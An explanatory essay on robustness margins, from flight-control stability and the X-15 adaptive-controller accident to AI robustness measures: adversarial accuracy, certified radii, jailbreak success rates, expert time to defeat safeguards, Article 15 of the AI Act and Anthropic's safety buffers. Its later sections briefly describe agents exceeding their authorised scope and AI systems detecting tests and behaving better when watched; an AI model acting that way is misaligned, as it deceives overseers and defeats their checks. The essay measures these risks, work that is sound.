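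An engineer had found the weakness before the crash. While testing an earlier version of the crashed aircraft's software, he noticed a low stability margin in one flight condition and caused a stall with a few full stick movements. A test pilot reproduced the stall with more difficulty and judged the margins sufficient, and the staff closed the report as "No action". A review group argued that such stick movements differ from precise flying and so are a poor measure of the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation. It called for more analysis, but nobody wrote the formal problem report that would have led to a software change.

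The crashed aircraft also differed from those on which the approval was based. It was more than 10 percent lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick could move 9 degrees to each side instead of the 7 degrees in the approved tests. Margins are measured from nominal values, and some of the nominal values in this case came from a different configuration.

The investigators do not report a measured phase margin for the Gripen's turn over Stockholm, and the 45 degrees that Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson give is a typical figure, so it is too simple to say that the aircraft crashed despite meeting its margins. The investigators do say that the numbers in the American military specifications are of limited use as a standard for handling, because they mostly describe an aircraft whose pilot is not actively part of the loop. Meeting those numbers is neither necessary nor sufficient for good handling.

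### Filters and new criteria

Saab changed the software, adding what FlightGlobal describes as 11 new filters in pitch, roll and yaw that restrict the pilot's commands when the surfaces approach their maximum speed. The filters also remove the delay when the pilot quickly reverses the stick. With an ordinary limiter, a surface that has fallen behind keeps moving in the old direction until the command meets it, whereas phase compensation makes the surface reverse as soon as the command does. In the 1 Hz example with a command of ±20 degrees, this would remove almost all of the 60 degrees of phase lag. However, the surface can end up away from the commanded position, so the software has to bring the two back together gradually.

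The French procurement agency told the Swedish investigators about a stricter approach on the Rafale fighter. Engineers record pilots' stick movements in a simulator and replay them by computer throughout the flight envelope. They look for every case where the aircraft comes near a physical limit, then restrict the pilot's commands in software until no such cases remain. The agency accepts that this gives up some of the aircraft's maximum performance. It had no fixed numerical criterion for pilot-induced oscillation and relied on theory, experience and precise flying tasks early in the test programme.

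Researchers also looked for criteria that designers could apply before flight. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995), produced for the U.S. Air Force, extended the analysis of pilot and aircraft to include actuator speed limits. In the same decade, Holger Duda of the German Aerospace Center proposed the open-loop onset point criterion. An engineer finds the frequency at which large stick movements first drive an actuator to its speed limit, then marks the loop's gain and phase at that frequency on a Nichols chart. If the point lies beyond a boundary, the criterion predicts an oscillation. This test resembles an exclusion region, but its result also depends on the actuator's speed limit and on how far the pilot can move the stick.

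New aircraft still often suffered from pilot-induced oscillation even though designers already had requirements for avoiding it, according to a report by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. In September 2004 an F/A-22, the production successor of the YF-22, crossed the wake of an F-16 at 500 knots while carrying two external tanks. According to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*, it began to oscillate in pitch with growing amplitude, and its horizontal tail moved at maximum speed throughout. The pilot landed safely. The U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) identifies the primary cause as a deficiency in the flight control system, which let the aircraft exceed its limits on angle of attack and acceleration.

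## Margins for flight controllers that adapt or learn

Many flight computers change their gains according to a stored schedule, as the autopilot with settings for 200 and 400 knots did. Engineers can calculate L, and therefore the margins, for every setting before the aircraft flies. An adaptive controller calculates its gains from the aircraft's behaviour. Its gains at any moment therefore depend on earlier gusts, commands and faults, so L is not fixed for a given speed and height.

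An engineer can still calculate the margins of an adaptive controller's loop by treating every gain as fixed at its present value. These frozen margins are a good guide if the gains change much more slowly than the aircraft moves. If the gains change about as fast, the aircraft can diverge even though the loop would be stable with the gains fixed at any of the values they take.

The military requirement of ±6 dB covers a gain that differs from nominal and stays there, so it does not rule out instability caused by a gain that keeps changing. Suppose feedback acts on an aircraft's nose like a spring, and the damping ratio is 0.1 at any fixed gain between half and double the nominal value. Each half cycle of a pitching motion is then 27 percent smaller than the one before. If the gain is instead half nominal while the nose moves away from the centre and double nominal while it returns, the spring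 is four times as stiff on the way back. Without damping, this would double the speed at which the nose passes the centre. Even with damping, the motion grows by 46 percent every half cycle.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 rocket plane's control surfaces had almost no effect at its highest altitudes but were very powerful at high speed lower down. The Air Force had the third aircraft, the X-15-3, fitted with the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The aircraft flew 65 times from December 1961, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971).

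The MH-96 controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had commanded and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. At a high gain, even a small difference moves the control surfaces a long way, so the aircraft follows the command closely despite changes in its aerodynamics. The controller therefore raised the gain until the loop through its actuators began to oscillate, and lowered it if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the aim as a gain margin of nearly zero.

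On the same aircraft type, NASA's rule for structural oscillations limited the gain to half the value that caused resonance on the ground, a margin of 6 dB. The MH-96's deliberate oscillation was at a lower frequency than any structural mode, and a filter kept the controller from exciting the structure. The two rules therefore concern different oscillations, but the adaptive loop's gain margin was still far below 6 dB.

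The MH-96 controller on the X-15 relied on correcting its own gain. If thinner air reduced the tail's effect to a quarter, the controller could raise its gain fourfold and leave the loop gain unchanged. That is a change of 12 dB, twice what a 6 dB margin covers. In a simulator, NASA made the basic X-15 so unstable that pilots could not fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain X-15s during re-entry, where it damped oscillations before the air became dense. In most other phases they rated the two systems about equally.

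The gain depended on the measured size of one small oscillation. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements all added signals at the same frequency, which lowered the gain unnecessarily. This was rarely a serious problem, because the minimum gain was enough for acceptable handling.

A large, slow command was more dangerous because it could drive the electronics to their limit and hide the oscillation, so that the gain rose past the point of instability. NASA reports that this caused pilots to briefly lose roll control on two flights. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch axis was using all their available movement.

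### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams launched the X-15-3 from a B-52 at 45,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, report that the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc one minute after launch, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted almost three minutes. NASA had never operated this experiment on a high-altitude flight.

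The noise lowered the MH-96's gain. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the controller also used the gain to switch automatic control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft above the atmosphere. It armed this control when the gain reached 90 percent and disarmed it when the gain fell to 60 percent. The automatic rocket control was therefore off, except for brief periods, throughout the part of the flight where Adams needed it, and no cockpit instrument showed that it was off.

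Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. He apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. The aircraft was flying sideways by the time it reached about 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound.

The X-15 came out of the spin near 120,000 feet, in an inverted dive. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that normally reduced the gain, so the gains had risen to their maximum. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air became denser, but it did not. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. They could no longer damp the aircraft's motion in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, killing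 the pilot, Adams.

### The controller's part in the accident

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the sequence and that the oscillation caused by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft.

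Several failures contributed to the accident. Management had not required the experiment to be tested under high-altitude flight conditions. Ground controllers saw erratic data and signs of a control problem, but repeatedly told Adams that he was looking good. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission, and that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise say in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that electrical power and instrument failures played a large part in the pilot's decisions.

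Thompson and Welsh list changes that would have prevented the final oscillation, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They still fault the adaptive design because it was supposed to work despite such practical limits. Their criticism seems fair. A fixed-gain X-15 might also have entered a spin, but its controller would not have raised its own gain during the descent.

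In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain the accident differently. They simulated the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. Their simulated X-15 drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive with the MH-96, but completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. The modern controller's equations include the actuators' travel limits, so it can subtract the error caused by a surface that has reached its limit and adapt only to the remaining error.

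The simulation by Dydek and colleagues supports the claim that an adaptive controller handles saturated actuators better when its equations include them. It does not support their broader claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They reconstructed the flight from radio transcripts, without recorded flight data, and could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. They also simulated a tail surface that had lost most of its effect, whereas NASA's records show electrical noise that reduced the gains and disabled the rockets.

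Engineers can still find the MH-96's weakness with older methods. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who reanalysed the accident, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the weakness. The reanalysis used describing functions, which replace a nonlinear part with the gain and phase lag it applies to a sine wave of a given amplitude, as in the earlier table for the rate-limited actuator.

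### How fast adaptation uses up delay margin

The bank-angle autopilot can show the effect of adaptation if it adjusts its own gain, k. Leave out its delay for the moment, and let the gain rise as long as there is an error, e:

de/dt = −ke, dk/dt = γe².

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. Errors are in degrees, and k starts at 3 per second, as before.

Such a rule helps when the aircraft changes. Suppose damage makes any deviation grow at a rate of four times its size per second. A fixed gain of 3 is too low to stop this growth, but the adaptive gain rises until it exceeds 4. With γ = 0.07, a deviation of 1 degree grows to 3.9 degrees before it starts to shrink. With γ = 0.27, it reaches only 2.2 degrees, so faster adaptation looks better.

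In the undamaged aircraft, k² + γe² stays constant under the two equations. A disturbance of e₀ degrees therefore raises the gain from 3 to √(9 + γe₀²) by the time the error has decayed to zero. With the gain frozen at that value, the loop transfer function is k/s and the delay margin is π/(2k).

| Adaptation speed γ | Gain after a 10° disturbance | Delay margin | Gain after a 20° disturbance | Delay margin |
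|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed gain) | 3 | 0.52 s | 3 | 0.52 s |
| 0.07 | 4 | 0.39 s | 6.1 | 0.26 s |
| 0.27 | 6 | 0.26 s | 10.8 | 0.15 s |

The frozen loop has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees in every case, so every case meets a requirement of 6 dB and 45 degrees. Only the delay margin shrinks as the controller adapts, by an amount that depends on how large a disturbance the aircraft has met. The gain never decreases, so with γ = 0.07, four separate disturbances of 10 degrees reduce the delay margin as much as one of 20 degrees.

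A delay already in the loop makes the gain rise further, because errors take longer to die away. For small disturbances, a delay of T seconds multiplies the rise by (1 + sin kT)/cos kT, where k is the gain. This factor is 2.4 for a gain of 3 and a delay of 0.26 seconds. Once kT exceeds π/2, the loop oscillates by itself. The oscillation keeps raising the gain, and the higher gain makes the oscillation grow faster.

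Engineers can find the delay margin of a real adaptive controller by simulating a manoeuvre with increasing amounts of added delay until the aircraft becomes unstable. The result applies only to that manoeuvre, so they also have to test larger commands, stronger gusts and failures. They can add delay in flight too, but margins estimated from flight data lag behind when the gain is changing.

### Limits on the adaptation

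Designers can keep a definite margin by capping the gain. For the autopilot with the 0.26-second delay, a cap of 3 preserves a frozen gain margin of 6 dB. A cap may not be enough when the gain changes quickly, as the example of the pitching nose shows.

By the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, a loop stays stable however fast its gain changes, as long as the gain remains within the range its disk margin covers. For the autopilot with a nominal gain of 3, that range is 1.7 to 5.3, so adaptation can change the gain at any speed within those limits without destabilising the loop. The designer still has to leave room for other errors, since with the gain held fixed at 5.3, the gain margin is only about 1 dB.

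NASA designed the adaptive control for its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, as an addition to a fixed-gain controller. The addition raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear in the signal. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins. If such an addition could at most double the gain, a fixed-gain design with a 12 dB margin would keep at least about 6 dB.

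Like the MH-96, the rocket's adaptive controller responds to oscillation, but it does not have to bring the loop to the edge of instability to find its normal gain. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 fighter. A separate controller matched the fighter's pitch rate to the rocket's, and the aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including extreme cases. These flights tested the algorithm in real conditions before the rocket's first launch, although the vehicle it steered was partly simulated.

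NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center also completed flight tests of adaptive control on a full-scale F-18. According to Less, one of the center's test pilots, the research was meant to make aircraft safer after structural damage or a control surface failure. The F-18 had a research flight control computer as well as its production one.

### Neural networks in the loop

A neural network calculates its output from many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training it on examples or in simulation. If the weights stay fixed in flight, the network is a complicated nonlinear controller but not an adaptive one. Engineers can then calculate its gain for small motions around any flight condition and use that to find the usual gain and phase margins.

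The difficulty is that a network can be accurate and still have the wrong gain. Suppose engineers train one to replace the rule 3e in the bank-angle autopilot, and it learns

N(e) = 3e + 0.3 sin(10e),

with e in degrees and the sine taken in radians. Its command is never wrong by more than 0.3 degrees per second. But the gain for small motions is the slope of N, which is 3 + 3 cos(10e) and varies between 0 and 6. Around level flight it is 6, so with the 0.26-second delay the autopilot has no gain margin at all. A test that compared only the network's commands with the correct ones would probably pass it.

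Checking the slope at many points would reveal the problem here, but a real network may have dozens of inputs, and its slope can change sharply between test points. Engineers can avoid this by proving that N(e)/e always lies between 1.7 and 5.3. The theorem behind the limits on adaptation then guarantees that the autopilot is stable for motions of any size. The proof applies to a network without internal memory, and engineers may reject a good controller if their bound on a large network is loose.

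A network that continues to learn in flight has both problems, because its weights depend on what has happened to the aircraft and each new set of weights has different slopes. Engineers could approve it in advance only by limiting what it may learn or how much its output can affect the control surfaces.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation authorities have approached learned components mainly through assurance, the evidence that developers built and checked a system properly. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a framework that it can extend to other areas of aviation.

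Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), the same two levels as EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning. A network that moves the elevator many times a second fits neither level well, because no person can review its commands. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

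EASA's summary of the 2025 proposal gives no numerical measure of robustness. A general framework could hardly contain one, because a gain margin makes sense for a feedback loop but not for software that recognises runways in camera images. The proposal is also less final than the FAA's 2024 guidance, whose margins of 6 dB and 60 degrees manufacturers can already use.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee, made up of SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114 groups. Its main document is a guideline for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

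Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is a natural way to train a flight controller, usually in simulation. The joint committee is dealing with it separately. EUROCAE lists a draft analysis of what the new standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. A manufacturer that wanted to certify such a controller in late 2026 would therefore be doing so before the analysis is due.

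The existing rules on feedback apply whether engineers calculated the gains or a network learned them. A learned controller that could excite the wing of a new airliner would still have to satisfy 25.629, and the manufacturer would have to show an adequate margin or justify another method. The machine-learning documents add requirements on how the controller is developed.

Engineers still use the classical margins for controllers whose gains are fixed after training, but translate them into delay margins and gain limits for controllers that adapt in flight. For an adaptive controller, the buyer and the contractor first have to agree on the disturbances, including the gusts the aircraft has already met. They did not need to discuss these to compare a fixed loop with the military table.

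## Numerical robustness requirements on AI systems today

A learned flight controller sits in a feedback loop, so engineers can at least try to give it a gain margin. An image classifier or a chatbot usually has no such loop. To measure its robustness, researchers instead count how often it fails under attack, prove that small changes to an input cannot alter its answer, or time how long experts need to get past its safeguards.

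Most robustness figures for AI systems are measurements, and a few are conventions that let researchers compare results. AI has almost no binding thresholds like those in the military table, which an aircraft must meet before the Air Force accepts it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no figure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set itself a numerical safety buffer in 2023 and dropped it 13 months later.

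### Image classifiers and 8/255

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a system err. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) states that an attacker can usually find a change so small that the image looks the same to a person but the classifier misclassifies it.

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually measure a perturbation by the largest change to any number, called the ℓ∞ norm, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, called the ℓ2 norm. They divide by 255 so the full range is 1. A limit of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps, or 3 percent of the range.

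This limit is the usual one for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks that RobustBench has tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It counts 30 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, at a limit of 4/255.

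The limit of 8 steps in pixel value probably spread from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT. They used it on CIFAR-10 when they trained networks on images that an attack had altered. This method, called adversarial training, became the standard defence, and later researchers had to use the same limit to compare their results with Madry's.

The limit is meant to be small enough to keep the changes hard to see, but that doesn't explain why it is 8/255 in particular, and ImageNet's limit is half as large. Even within 8/255, some attacks change what the image appears to show. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who tested their own network in 2024, estimated that people would therefore classify only about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly.

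Accuracy also declines steadily with the size of the perturbation, with no sign of a boundary at 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a small network on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training:

| Largest change to any number | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47% |
| 12/255 | 33% |
| 16/255 | 22% |
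| 32/255 | 11% |

Random guessing would get 10 percent.

Better networks are much more accurate at 8/255, though still not accurate enough for safety-critical use. The ten that *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ranged from 43.2 to 70.7 percent accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported about 74 percent in 2024, at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. Without an attack, the best ordinary classifiers get nearly every CIFAR-10 image right.

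A score at 8/255 covers only one type of change, just as a good gain margin does not rule out a poor phase margin. An attacker who turns a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 255 steps each, far outside the limit, although a person might not notice. *Auto-ART* therefore tests networks under several norms, and reports that this exposes failures that testing under a single norm misses.

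The score is also only an upper bound, because a better attack might change the answer for an image where AutoAttack fails. Cohen and colleagues list several defences that looked robust until stronger attacks broke them.

### Certified radius

A certified radius avoids this problem. It is a distance from a particular image within which a proof guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. As *LiST* (2026) explains, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

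One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how steeply the network's scores can change. Suppose that moving an image by a distance d can change the score of each class by at most d, and that "cat" leads the next class by 0.8. A move of 0.4 can lower the score for "cat" by at most 0.4 and raise its rival's by at most 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4. The proof for the learned autopilot used a similar limit, that N(e)/e stays between 1.7 and 5.3.

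Calculating the exact limit for an existing network is intractable in general, so designers often build the limit into the network. This tends to make the network less expressive, so it may not produce the large leads that certification requires.

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. It claims the best certified accuracy on nearly every measure it reports for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The exception is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, where a 2022 method scores higher, at 49 percent.

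That 49 percent is not directly comparable with the 74 percent under attack at 8/255, because the two results use different norms. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 perturbation of 108/255 evenly over all of them can change each by

108 / √3072 ≈ 1.9 steps.

The certificate therefore covers every perturbation that changes each number by up to 1.9 steps, compared with 8 steps in the RobustBench test. It also covers some larger changes to a few numbers, which the RobustBench limit excludes.

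### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use a different method that works with a network of any size. They make many copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classify each copy with the network, and take the most common result.

If an attacker moves the original image slightly, the noisy copies move with it. Most of the positions the copies could have occupied before the change are still likely afterwards, so the vote cannot shift by much. Suppose the network gives the most common answer for a fraction p of the copies. After a change of size δ, the fraction is at least

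Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The answer cannot change while this fraction is above one half, so the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.25 and the network recognises a cat in 97.7 percent of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. A change of 0.3 could lower the share of votes for "cat" to 79 percent at worst. If the network recognised the cat in only 90 percent of the copies, the radius would be 0.32.

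The true value of p is unknown because the network can classify only a finite number of copies, so Cohen and colleagues use a statistical lower bound. Even if the network recognises the cat in all of 1,000 copies, one can conclude only that p is at least 99.3 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. A larger sample would raise the radius.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. They also reported how much ordinary accuracy on ImageNet is lost at larger radii, choosing for each radius the noise level that gave the best certified accuracy.

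| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

These results date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that had been made to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes even without an attack. The perturbations are also small. A radius of 1.0 covers changes of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels, or 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, in a photograph with about 50,000 pixels.

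Researchers choose these radii to compare methods. No general rule requires a company that deploys a classifier to certify any particular percentage of its images at any radius.

### Attack success rates for language models

Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images. Adding "not" changes very few characters but reverses a sentence's meaning, and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. Testers of language models therefore seldom limit the size of the change. They collect or write attacks and count how many succeed.

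The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Developers report such rates in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany a new model. The rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, what they counted as a success and how many attempts they allowed. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten attempts and 63 percent in 100. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 1 percent and 63 percent for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

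A low rate over a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023, has its own experts attack them and records how long the attacks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, collects the results.

The institute's experts look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules that works for many different requests. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours for some models tested about six months apart.

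The experts still defeated every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that protection varied between companies. Davies reports that it also varied within a single model, where safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to defeat and those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single figure for the whole model would hide that difference, as a single stability margin can hide a weak structural mode.

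Davies also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributes the improvement to engineering effort. This suggests that models may not become robust just by becoming more capable, though a correlation across a limited number of models is weak evidence about cause.

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is easier to relate to a real threat than an attack success rate is. A safeguard that takes a specialist 7 hours to defeat will stop most casual misuse. But this time depends on the specialist's skill, tools and knowledge of earlier attacks, all of which improve. It also covers only finding an attack, not using it. If the specialist publishes the method, the next person may need only a few minutes.

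### Actions outside the authorised scope

An AI agent can run programs, send messages and change files, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Whoever assigns the task normally limits what the agent may do, for example by allowing it to edit one project's files but not to access the company's customer records. Testers can measure the share of runs in which the agent exceeds that limit.

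An agent may exceed its authority without any attacker involved, either because the task is easier that way or because it has misunderstood its instructions. The rate therefore measures a different weakness from an attack success rate, and an agent that resists hostile instructions well can still fail to stay within legitimate ones.

Showing that a violation rate is low takes many tests, whether engineers are testing an AI system or sampling flight conditions at random. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent runs without a violation.

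Even that calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always show its systems will not commit sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If an agent behaved better when it detected a test, the measured rate would be too low, and repeating the same test would not correct the error.

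The rate also counts all violations equally, so an agent reading one unauthorised file counts the same as an agent deleting a customer database. A requirement would have to define the authorised scope, the tasks and the severity of each violation for a limit such as one in 10,000 to mean the same thing to two companies.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or identifying people by their faces. Others are safety components of products that the European Union already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

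According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup systems are one accepted way to achieve this.

Article 15 names adversarial examples and requires measures against them where appropriate. Systems that continue to learn after sale may also take in their own biased outputs as new training data, which the article calls a feedback loop. Developers must reduce the resulting bias as far as possible.

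The article sets no perturbation size, maximum failure rate or required hours of expert testing. It requires developers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness. It leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The article is similar in form to civil aviation rule 25.629, which requires "a proper margin of stability" and leaves the size of that margin to guidance.

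The article does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the original requirements were due to apply.

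The European Union treats aviation separately, but when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. These requirements may therefore apply to aircraft through rules like the ones EASA has begun to propose.

### Standards that could supply the numbers

Article 15 gives no number because European product laws usually state a general requirement and leave the details to harmonised standards, which a company can follow to show that it complies. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are late in writing the standards for the AI Act. The Parliament and Council give this delay as one reason for the postponement.

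The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gains this status only after the Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately and then has a reference to it published in the Official Journal of the European Union. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if members approved it at the earlier enquiry stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that stage are then left for the next version. A disputed robustness figure could therefore come into use before the committee had dealt with members' objections.

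The first major result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to set a minimum level of robustness for a particular model.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the other major European drafts as of July, none of which has a title about robustness. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality and the accuracy of computer vision, among other subjects.

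The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, comes closest, because Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem. According to iTeh Standards, the document provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. These criteria could include numbers, but they could also be a list of tests that a company has to perform. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives a publication date of January 2027.

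The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, published in 2023, covers how to choose and use formal methods, which prove properties such as a certified radius mathematically. The stated scope of that part contains no minimum radius. A manufacturer could use it to show that a classifier tolerates perturbations of 2/255, but would need another source to decide whether that was enough.

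### Safety buffers in company policies

The nearest thing to a numerical margin in AI came from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which committed the company to pause training before a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic could not test a model continuously during training, so a model might pass that point between tests.

Anthropic therefore aimed to design tests that would give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, the same amount of computation counts as twice as much effective compute. Anthropic estimated effective compute from the model's measured abilities, such as how well it predicted unseen text.

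Anthropic sized the buffer from the interval between tests, which was a fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a test triggers a warning at 100 units and the dangerous ability appears at 600, a sixfold buffer. A model tested at 99 units does not trigger the warning. Anthropic tests it again at 396 units and gets the warning when effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous ability appears. With a fourfold buffer, the ability would appear at 400 units, so the model could become dangerous while the evaluators were still working.

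The factor of 6 was thus derived more clearly than the 6 dB in the military specification, at least for the part that covers delay in testing. But it still depended on knowing that the warning came at a sixth of the dangerous level. Anthropic was trying to predict abilities that no model had yet shown, and an error of a factor of 2 in that prediction would have exceeded the remaining factor of 1.5.

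Other developers published testing intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase. Google DeepMind also wanted an adequate safety buffer but did not specify its size. An interval limits how much a model can develop between tests, but without a stated buffer it does not show how close the model is to being dangerous when a test gives a warning.

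In version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced its buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. In its list of changes, Anthropic explains that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. It kept the fourfold interval in that version but raised the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six.

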